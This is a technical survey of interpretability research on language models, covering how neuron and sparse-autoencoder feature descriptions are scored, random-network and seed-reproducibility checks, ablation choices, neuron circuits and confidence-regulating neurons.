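| Faithfulness | Whether amplifying or removing the feature changes the model's output as the description implies |

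Together, these measures can help identify what is wrong with a description. If it is too broad, for instance, responsiveness and purity are both low. Newly written texts can include cases that are rare in existing collections, but they may be simpler and more obvious than natural text.

Another approach allows a neuron more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's activating texts into simple components and groups these into clusters, each with its own description. For neurons in the fifth layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it reports a score of 0.453 with about five clusters per neuron, before a final refinement step. The extra descriptions suit polysemantic neurons, but five descriptions also have more chances than one to match a given text, so a fair comparison would give every method the same number of descriptions.

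The largest recent test, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026), covers the whole range of activation for more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote a description of each feature from a small set of highly activating examples. A second language model then received the description and three new examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and had to rank them by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six, or 17%.

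On average, the order was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Descriptions of features are therefore far better than chance, but more than a third of the rankings contain a mistake. The gap between the two groups is small on average, but it reached 5.9 percentage points in one of the seven autoencoder designs. In two others, the top quarter did slightly better. The gap is still a concern because researchers explaining a model's behaviour are most likely to rely on the features that contribute most.

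Zhang and Wang designed the ranking test to avoid two problems with older tests. If a test asks only whether a feature is active, and the feature is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample may contain no active tokens. Any description then gets full marks if the judge always answers "inactive". Other tests divide activations into ten equal steps up to the maximum, so a single extreme value can push nearly all the others into the lowest steps. Zhang and Wang also invented 80 features and wrote an incorrect description of each by swapping its high and medium activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, the ten-step method did so in 67, and tests of active versus inactive did so in at most 22.

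A ranking may still be wrong because the feature responds to unrelated things, because the description is poor, or because the judging model misapplied a good description. Across six autoencoders, Zhang and Wang used two models to write descriptions and two to judge them, and the gap between the groups persisted on average. A quirk of one model is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the 62–64% still reflects the whole procedure as well as the features.

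### Choosing texts and choosing rate maps

A figure showing the rate maps of a network's 25 most grid-like units and a list of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly both show the most favourable data, but they omit different things. The figure omits most of the units, though each map still covers the whole arena, including the places where the unit is inactive. The list omits nearly all of the inputs, even if the researcher picked the neuron at random.

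Reading a neuron from its strongest examples is like plotting only the 20 strongest of the 400 bins in a grid-like unit's rate map. If one firing spot were stronger than the others, most of those bins could lie within it, and the unit would look like a place cell. Language-model researchers can also select among neurons, by printing only those with the neatest lists of texts. When there are many neurons to choose from, some of those lists may look neat by chance.

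Grid-cell researchers also knew in advance what pattern they were looking for, so they could score random maps with the same formula as trained units. Someone who names a neuron after reading its texts has no fixed formula, because they can fit the description to whatever the texts happen to share. The random sentences in the BERT study give a rough idea of how often people find a pattern by chance. When each annotator's judgement is counted separately, people saw one in about a third of the random sets.

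The sentiment neuron lies between these cases. Nobody had predicted that a single unit would track sentiment, but the reviews already had positive and negative labels, which the researchers could not adjust to suit the unit.

Researchers who look only for a known pattern can miss other important units. A search for hexagons alone would have missed the band cells that Schøyen's network depended on most. Reading a neuron's strongest examples without a particular pattern in mind can reveal a kind of neuron that nobody thought to look for, such as the one that responds to certain nouns after "on".

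A description written after seeing a neuron's strongest examples can become a prediction if the researcher fixes its wording and tests it on new texts. Those texts need to come from a different kind of source. More questions from Quora would probably have seemed to confirm that neuron 221 responds to the meaning of songs, but texts from novels and Wikipedia contradicted that description.

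## Random networks and repeated training as checks on language-model units

An accurate description of a neuron or feature can still reveal little about what a model has learned. An untrained model might contain features that are just as easy to describe, or the feature might disappear when someone repeats the training with another seed. Grid-cell researchers ran into both problems. Smoothed noise scored as well as the units in Banino's network, and some settings produced grids with one seed but not with others. Language-model researchers have since run similar checks, mostly on sparse autoencoder features.

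### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons are polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are active at a time, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers by the AI company Anthropic.

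Suppose a layer has two neurons but three topics to represent. Snow activates the first neuron, law activates the second, and music activates both at 0.71 each. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to snow and music and the second to law and music. The layer can still tell the three topics apart as long as they appear separately. But a text about both snow and law activates the two neurons equally, just as a text about music does.

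A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the topics from the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f sets negative values to zero, so each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The matching column of W_dec, called a decoder vector, is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

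L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises feature activity. The programmer chooses λ, which sets the balance between them. The decoder vectors usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

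In the example, an autoencoder could rebuild the music activations exactly with either a music feature at strength 1 or snow and law features at 0.71 each. The penalty is λ for the first and 1.42λ for the second, so training favours the music feature. This preference can also produce the wrong features: if snow and law always appeared together, a single combined feature would have a lower penalty than two separate ones. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no objective of this kind can reliably separate features that always occur together.

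Real autoencoders are much larger. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features to rebuild lists of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 features active per token in one of their settings. The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand a feature or whether the language model uses it, so researchers have to test both separately.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

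In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of them.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
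| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training |
| Re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random ones of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but kept the trained lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output |
| Noise control | Kept the trained model but gave it fresh random numbers at every occurrence of a token |

The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then received texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

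In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between the two versions. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low.

A random transformer can do this well because it still receives real text. Suppose each token's list of numbers is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where z holds the feature strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the strengths. An autoencoder can then recover structure that was already in the text. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a random network might also make its inputs look sparser. They left open how much each effect contributes.

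The noise control removes this structure by giving the same word different numbers each time it appears. It shows that the scores can fall, but it is a very easy baseline to beat, so the trained model would have looked impressive if Heap and colleagues had used only this control.

### What the scores leave out

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models' features when they measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained model, this spread increased in later layers, while the randomised models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

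A feature that is active only on the word "nature" is easy to describe, and a judge given the right description can predict almost perfectly where it will be active. A more abstract feature, such as one for broken promises, is harder to predict and may score lower even though it reveals more about what the model has learned. The average score is therefore higher when the features are simple, as well as when the descriptions are accurate.

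Commenters made this point in a forum thread about the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One noted that all three random-model features they had seen in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens. The thread also quotes Anthropic's account of a check it ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would.

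This reply explains the high scores, but it also supports the main criticism, because an average that mixes simple and abstract features can't show whether training produced the abstract ones. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines and more direct measures of abstractness. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

Other measures better separate trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia 1B before and after the model itself was trained. The trained model did much better on most measures based on labelled concepts, including whether a few features were enough to identify a concept. The random model scored higher on one measure, which checks whether removing features affects only the intended concept. *SAEBench* warns that this comparison may mislead, because classifiers on a random model start with lower accuracy.

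### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They kept the real activations of Gemma 2 2B and fixed either the decoder vectors or the encoder weights at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

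The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder. With one autoencoder design, descriptions of its features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% after full training. With another, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%. In a test that changed features to edit facts, such as moving Paris from France to Japan, it matched or beat the fully trained version.

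These results are less surprising than they sound, because a vector can change a lot during training while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. It can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. The completely frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse. They explained only 58–60% of the variance, and the version with frozen decoder vectors scored 0.57–0.62 on fact editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained autoencoder. The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders therefore holds mainly for the soft-frozen version.

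Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew the true features. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct total number of features and average number of active ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

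This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features, because the researchers could compare the learned features with the true ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. So the failure depends on both the design and the data, and reconstruction scores can be similar whether or not the true features are recovered.

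### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

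The test applies the same analysis to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even that few can be enough to pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper applies this check to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. Averaging the activations over a review preserves some information about its words even in a random network, and words such as "terrible" are enough to predict sentiment fairly well.

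In a similar test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers showed a significant advantage. When the researchers used Pythia 160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names, the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

If a layer fails the test, the researchers have found no evidence that training added to what a random network passes along, though the layer may still contain the information. The failure matters for a claim such as "this model has learned to recognise sentiment", but less for someone who only wants to read sentiment from the activations.

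The same test would suit the sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found. One could find the single unit in each randomised copy of their network that best separates positive from negative reviews, then compare its accuracy with the real neuron's 92.30%. Since the unit from each copy is also the best of 4,096, the comparison accounts for the effect of selecting the best unit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that chance is only part of the problem, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. A better significance test will not distinguish between them. Repeating the analysis can reveal that there are several, because different runs may produce different explanations.

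### Neurons that recur across models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 medium models trained with different random seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens of text and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four, including on passages where the neurons were weakly active or inactive.

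With so many tokens, sampling error contributes almost nothing to the correlations. But two unrelated neurons may still correlate because both respond to something common, such as punctuation. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other models. A neuron's excess correlation is

average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

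For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures has an excess of 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that this cutoff was arbitrary.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first model (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia 160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. Neurons that had a close match in one other model usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.105 higher on average than the best correlation in the least similar model.

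Many of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to one word, others to the position in the text, and one to whether the previous token contained a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most to the letter itself and less to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning.

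The low share shows that most individual neurons are specific to their model, even though the models shared an architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions because they favour similarity, so models that differ in more ways will probably have fewer neurons in common. The models may still share more than 1.3% of their knowledge, because one model might represent a topic with a single neuron and another with a combination of three, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss that match.

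A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), also used five models and tracked them during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous. Over 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal later, so they are more than a passing coincidence of similar training.

### Autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model can learn different features. A recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread sets the starting directions of the autoencoder's decoder vectors at random, so they differ from seed to seed.

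Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair features across the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

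Only 42% of the features were shared, and the share was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The cosine cutoff for counting a feature as shared is not unreasonably strict, but it is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest match to a random direction among 32,768 others would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these "orphans" were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in another autoencoder was only 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another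 run.

The proportion of features that autoencoders shared fell with their size and rose with longer training. Starting from the same seed can also make autoencoders look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and suspected that this explained why another group had matched the autoencoders' features so successfully.

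Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that suitable designs can make features much more consistent, and that researchers should routinely measure this consistency. They pair the features of two autoencoders and average the cosines, ignoring signs. TopK autoencoders reached 0.80 on language-model activations. This average does not show how many features the autoencoders share. If 70% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would also be 0.80, though 30% of the features would have no real counterpart.

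To support their case, Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two autoencoders that rebuild the data perfectly must have the same features. The proof uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features, k is the number active at once, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For their toy problem, with 16 features and 3 active, this is about 940,000 examples. They obtained an average cosine of 0.97 with only 50,000, so the proof clearly requires more examples than necessary. Still, for 16,384 features with 64 active, the required number of examples has more than 360 digits, so the theorem gives little assurance about real autoencoders.

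The two groups also disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an activity penalty than with TopK, but TopK was more stable in Song and colleagues' toy problem. Recommending either design for consistency is therefore premature.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a matching feature, meaning one whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

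The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because they also required the encoder vectors to match and used twice as many features on a different model. But the large number of runs makes it possible to measure how often each feature recurs, which is more useful than a single average.

The stable features, those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, usually had more effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction hurt both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing four times as many unstable features more than made up for the difference in frequency.

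Descriptions of unstable features also contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (38.9% versus 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% versus 32.0%). Unstable features more often responded to spelling, capitals or punctuation.

Yet the unstable features together covered much the same part of the activation space in different runs, so they were not simply noise. Suppose one autoencoder has four perpendicular features, and another has four that are each an equal mixture of those, with different signs. No feature in the first would count as shared, because its cosine with any feature in the second is at most 0.5. But the two sets can represent the same activations, just as mixed units could replace the originals in Banino's linear layer.

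This supports claims about a group of features even where claims about a single feature fail. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that the overall properties of autoencoders were nearly identical across three seeds, although the individual features differed. Researchers are still investigating why the features differ. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a feature's stability to crowding by its neighbours, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can function well without reproducible features.

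### Claims about one model and about a class of models

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in one GPT-2 model that responds to the names of rivers, tests it thoroughly, and finds no counterpart in four models trained with other seeds. The finding is true of the first model and matters to anyone who uses it. But it does not support the claim that GPT-2 models develop river neurons. To make that claim, the researcher would need to know how often such neurons appear when the training is repeated.

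Finding a neuron in every model from a few training runs still leaves much uncertainty about how often it recurs. If all four other models have the neuron, the true recurrence rate could still be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The first model doesn't count because the researcher chose the neuron after finding it there. If all 95 of 95 other models had the neuron, the lower limit would be about 97%.

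What a repetition can support also depends on what changes between the runs.

| What changes | What recurrence supports |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's seed | The feature does not depend on one random start of the autoencoder |
| The language model's seed | Models with this architecture and training data tend to develop the unit |
| The architecture or training data | A wider class of models tends to develop it |

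Paulo and Belrose's nine autoencoders and Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 all belong in the top row. Both studies retrained the autoencoder but kept the language model fixed, so even a feature that appears in every run may be specific to that language model. Gurnee found neurons that recurred across separately trained language models, which supports a broader claim.

Finding the same kind of unit in repeated training runs can't replace a comparison with a random baseline. Banino's grid-like units appeared in every run, but they didn't score higher than smoothed noise. Features that respond to single tokens would probably also recur in autoencoders trained on many different random transformers, because the text contains the same tokens each time.

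An orphan feature can still be useful for studying the model in which it appeared. Its direction exists in that model's activation space whether or not another autoencoder finds it, and researchers can test how changing the activations along it affects the model. Seed dependence is a bigger problem for claims that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. But an autoencoder trained with a different seed might find a deception feature that the first one missed.

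## Testing what a selective language-model neuron does

A neuron can fit its description perfectly and still have little effect on the model's output. Researchers first argued about how a unit's selectivity relates to its importance when studying image classifiers, where it is easier to say what a unit is selective for.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units in several classifiers by how strongly they prefer one class of image:

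selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that is active only on dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then fixed individual units at zero and measured how much worse the network did. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In one that sorts small photos into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They warned that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

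Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by looking at accuracy on single classes. They studied a network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of place and has a unit that responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-affected class, so the two papers' results are compatible.

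Judging a unit by its worst-affected class exaggerates its role somewhat, because even a random disturbance will affect some of the 365 classes more than others. The evidence for the bed unit is convincing because the affected classes are the ones anyone would predict from the images that activate it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

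Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that removing a unit after training can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With 20 seeds per setting, a moderate negative α reduced average selectivity in one network from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another network, a negative α reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity even slightly reduced accuracy. With a negative α, even the most selective combination of units the researchers could find became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units into combinations.

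This experiment shows that classifiers can do well without very selective units, much as a network can path-integrate without grid-like ones. But a network that has a bed unit may still need it to recognise bedrooms, and ablating the unit tests whether it does.

The dispute also bears on how to test neurons in language models, where averaging performance over varied text can hide a neuron's effect. Suppose removing a neuron raises the prediction loss by 1 on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere. The average loss rises by only 0.0001, although the neuron matters a great deal for those tokens. A fair test compares the increase in loss on texts where the neuron should matter, according to its description, with the increase on other texts.

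### Deleting the sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found could classify film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the other units could classify reviews without it. They used the original network's weights and trained new classifiers on different sets of units.

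| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on sentences from film reviews | Accuracy on full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron made almost no difference, so the other units together hold nearly all the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random set of 100 units, and most did better on the film-review sentences than the sentiment neuron alone. Comparing 100 units with one favors the larger set, but the result does show that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network.

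Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and then retrained the classifier. The language model always ran with the neuron intact, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses it. Radford and colleagues had some evidence that it does. When they overwrote the neuron's value while the model was generating reviews, the reviews became positive or negative to match. A neuron can therefore influence what a model writes even when a classifier can easily do without it.

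Donnelly and Roegiest found another weakness in the accuracy figures, which rely on the units' values at the end of each text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging the values over the whole text largely prevented this drop. The final values evidently reflect the last few words as well as the opinion expressed in the whole text.

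### Choosing a replacement value

The result of ablating a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose the activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, half of all statements are true, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the model's score for answering "true". The table shows how different replacement values affect that score on a true statement.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in score for "true" | Dose |
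|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Resampling from another true statement | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampling from a false statement | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | −5 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look six times as important as mean ablation does. Most of the difference comes from the neuron's average contribution of 2.5, which is the same whether a particular statement is true or false. Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen text, so the effect varies from draw to draw. In this example the effect averages −0.5, the same as with mean ablation, but the two can differ when later layers respond nonlinearly.

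The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They pair each text with one that has the opposite answer. If the neuron's activations on the two texts are a and a′, with midpoint m, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two texts, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the opposite text. In the example, zero ablation corresponds to a dose of −5, far outside the natural range.

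Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. If a neuron's activation is 0 on 90% of texts and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never has. Mean ablation therefore changes the neuron's activation on every text, while zero ablation changes it on only 10% of them. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging in image classifiers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports zero ablation to be more damaging for whole attention heads and blocks of neurons in a language model, where later layers may depend on the constant part of each component's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by searching for the constant that does the least harm.

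### Why other components compensate

Even a sensible replacement can give a misleading result if other components compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that in factual recall, removing one attention layer can cause another to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation after the removal of single attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens. The compensation was incomplete and noisy. Part of it came from a few "erasure" neurons, which normally cancel some of what earlier components write.

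An erasure neuron can make a model appear to compensate for damage without any special response to it. If a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and an erasure neuron responds by subtracting 1, the net contribution is 2. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains compensation in general. They tested four language models on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, they changed the dose of one or two important neurons and measured how much other components contributed to the answer. A component that switched on only after damage should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, then suddenly more. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 components changed roughly linearly with dose over the natural range, and 52 of these worked against the important neurons.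 The fitted lines also predicted the results at doses left out of the fit. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on in this task. However, the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so compensation elsewhere may work differently.

In the same experiment, replacing one neuron's activation in Llama 3 8B Instruct with its activation from the opposite statement reduced the model's combined margin for the right answers from 7.78 to 3.67. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that this neuron carries 52.7% of the effect. However, the swap both removes the neuron's information and makes it favour the wrong answer. If the margin changes in proportion to the activation, holding the neuron midway between the two activations would reduce the margin by only about 26%. That is still remarkable for one neuron out of more than 450,000.

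### Circuits made of neurons

Most behaviour depends on many neurons, so researchers also look for circuits, sets of components that can perform a task together. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

Each term is the model's performance under that condition. If the full model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone 3.7 points and the fully ablated model 1 point, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. A good circuit should also be complete, meaning that ablating it destroys the behaviour. This test helps reveal backup components outside the circuit.

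Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of single neurons can be small. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete under mean ablation. The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons.

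Sparse autoencoder features did better in earlier comparisons partly because the alternative was the combined output of a block of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of individual neurons before the block mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's importance with a better method, based on a simplified linear version of the model. With both changes, neuron circuits needed about as few components as feature circuits. They ran the final tests on the original model, so the result does not depend on the simplification.

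They then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they read automated descriptions to sort 23 of these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group changed the model's answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. These demonstrations make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the groups by hand and showed results at only one strength for each.

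They tested one of the "say a capital" neurons by scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The test covers more than one striking example and doesn't push the neuron far from its usual activity. Applying the same scaling to other influential neurons in the layer would show whether only a neuron for capitals can produce this change.

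Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest that neurons and learned features can give similar circuits partly because many of the features correspond to single neurons. They studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a block's output from its input. In late layers of the models they tested, more than half of all feature activations typically came from features whose input and output directions closely matched those of one neuron.

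These neuron-like features were also the most reproducible. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron-like ones had a strong match in a transcoder trained with another seed, and they made up 78% of all features with such a match. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoders, with about a million features, roughly half of the recurring features did not match a neuron, so their claim that only neuron-like features recur is too strong.

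Neither neurons nor transcoder features are better for every purpose. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons for each token and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. Without the correction, the neurons did worse. Some transcoders also gave better circuits than neurons at practical sizes. In tests on particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the best neuron.

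Neurons also remained polysemantic across their full range of activations. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but examples from the whole range were harder to interpret. A neuron can therefore belong in a circuit even if no short description covers everything that activates it.

Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but greater sparsity reduces capability somewhat. Findings from these models may depend on the sparsity constraint and not apply to ordinary models, just as grid-like units can depend on a constraint the programmer added.

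### Neurons that regulate confidence

For some neurons, a list of the inputs that activate them most strongly would probably not reveal their effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons", which change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy measures this spread, and higher entropy means lower confidence.

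The mechanism depends on the last two steps of the model's calculation. The model first normalises the token's final list of numbers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a table of weights, the unembedding, to get a score for every possible next token. In GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 numbers, and the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in this 768-dimensional space to nearly zero. The output of entropy neurons lies mostly along these directions.

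The output of these neurons adds almost nothing directly to any token's score. But it increases the standard deviation, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the scores shrink by half, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token is still the most likely, but the entropy has risen from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

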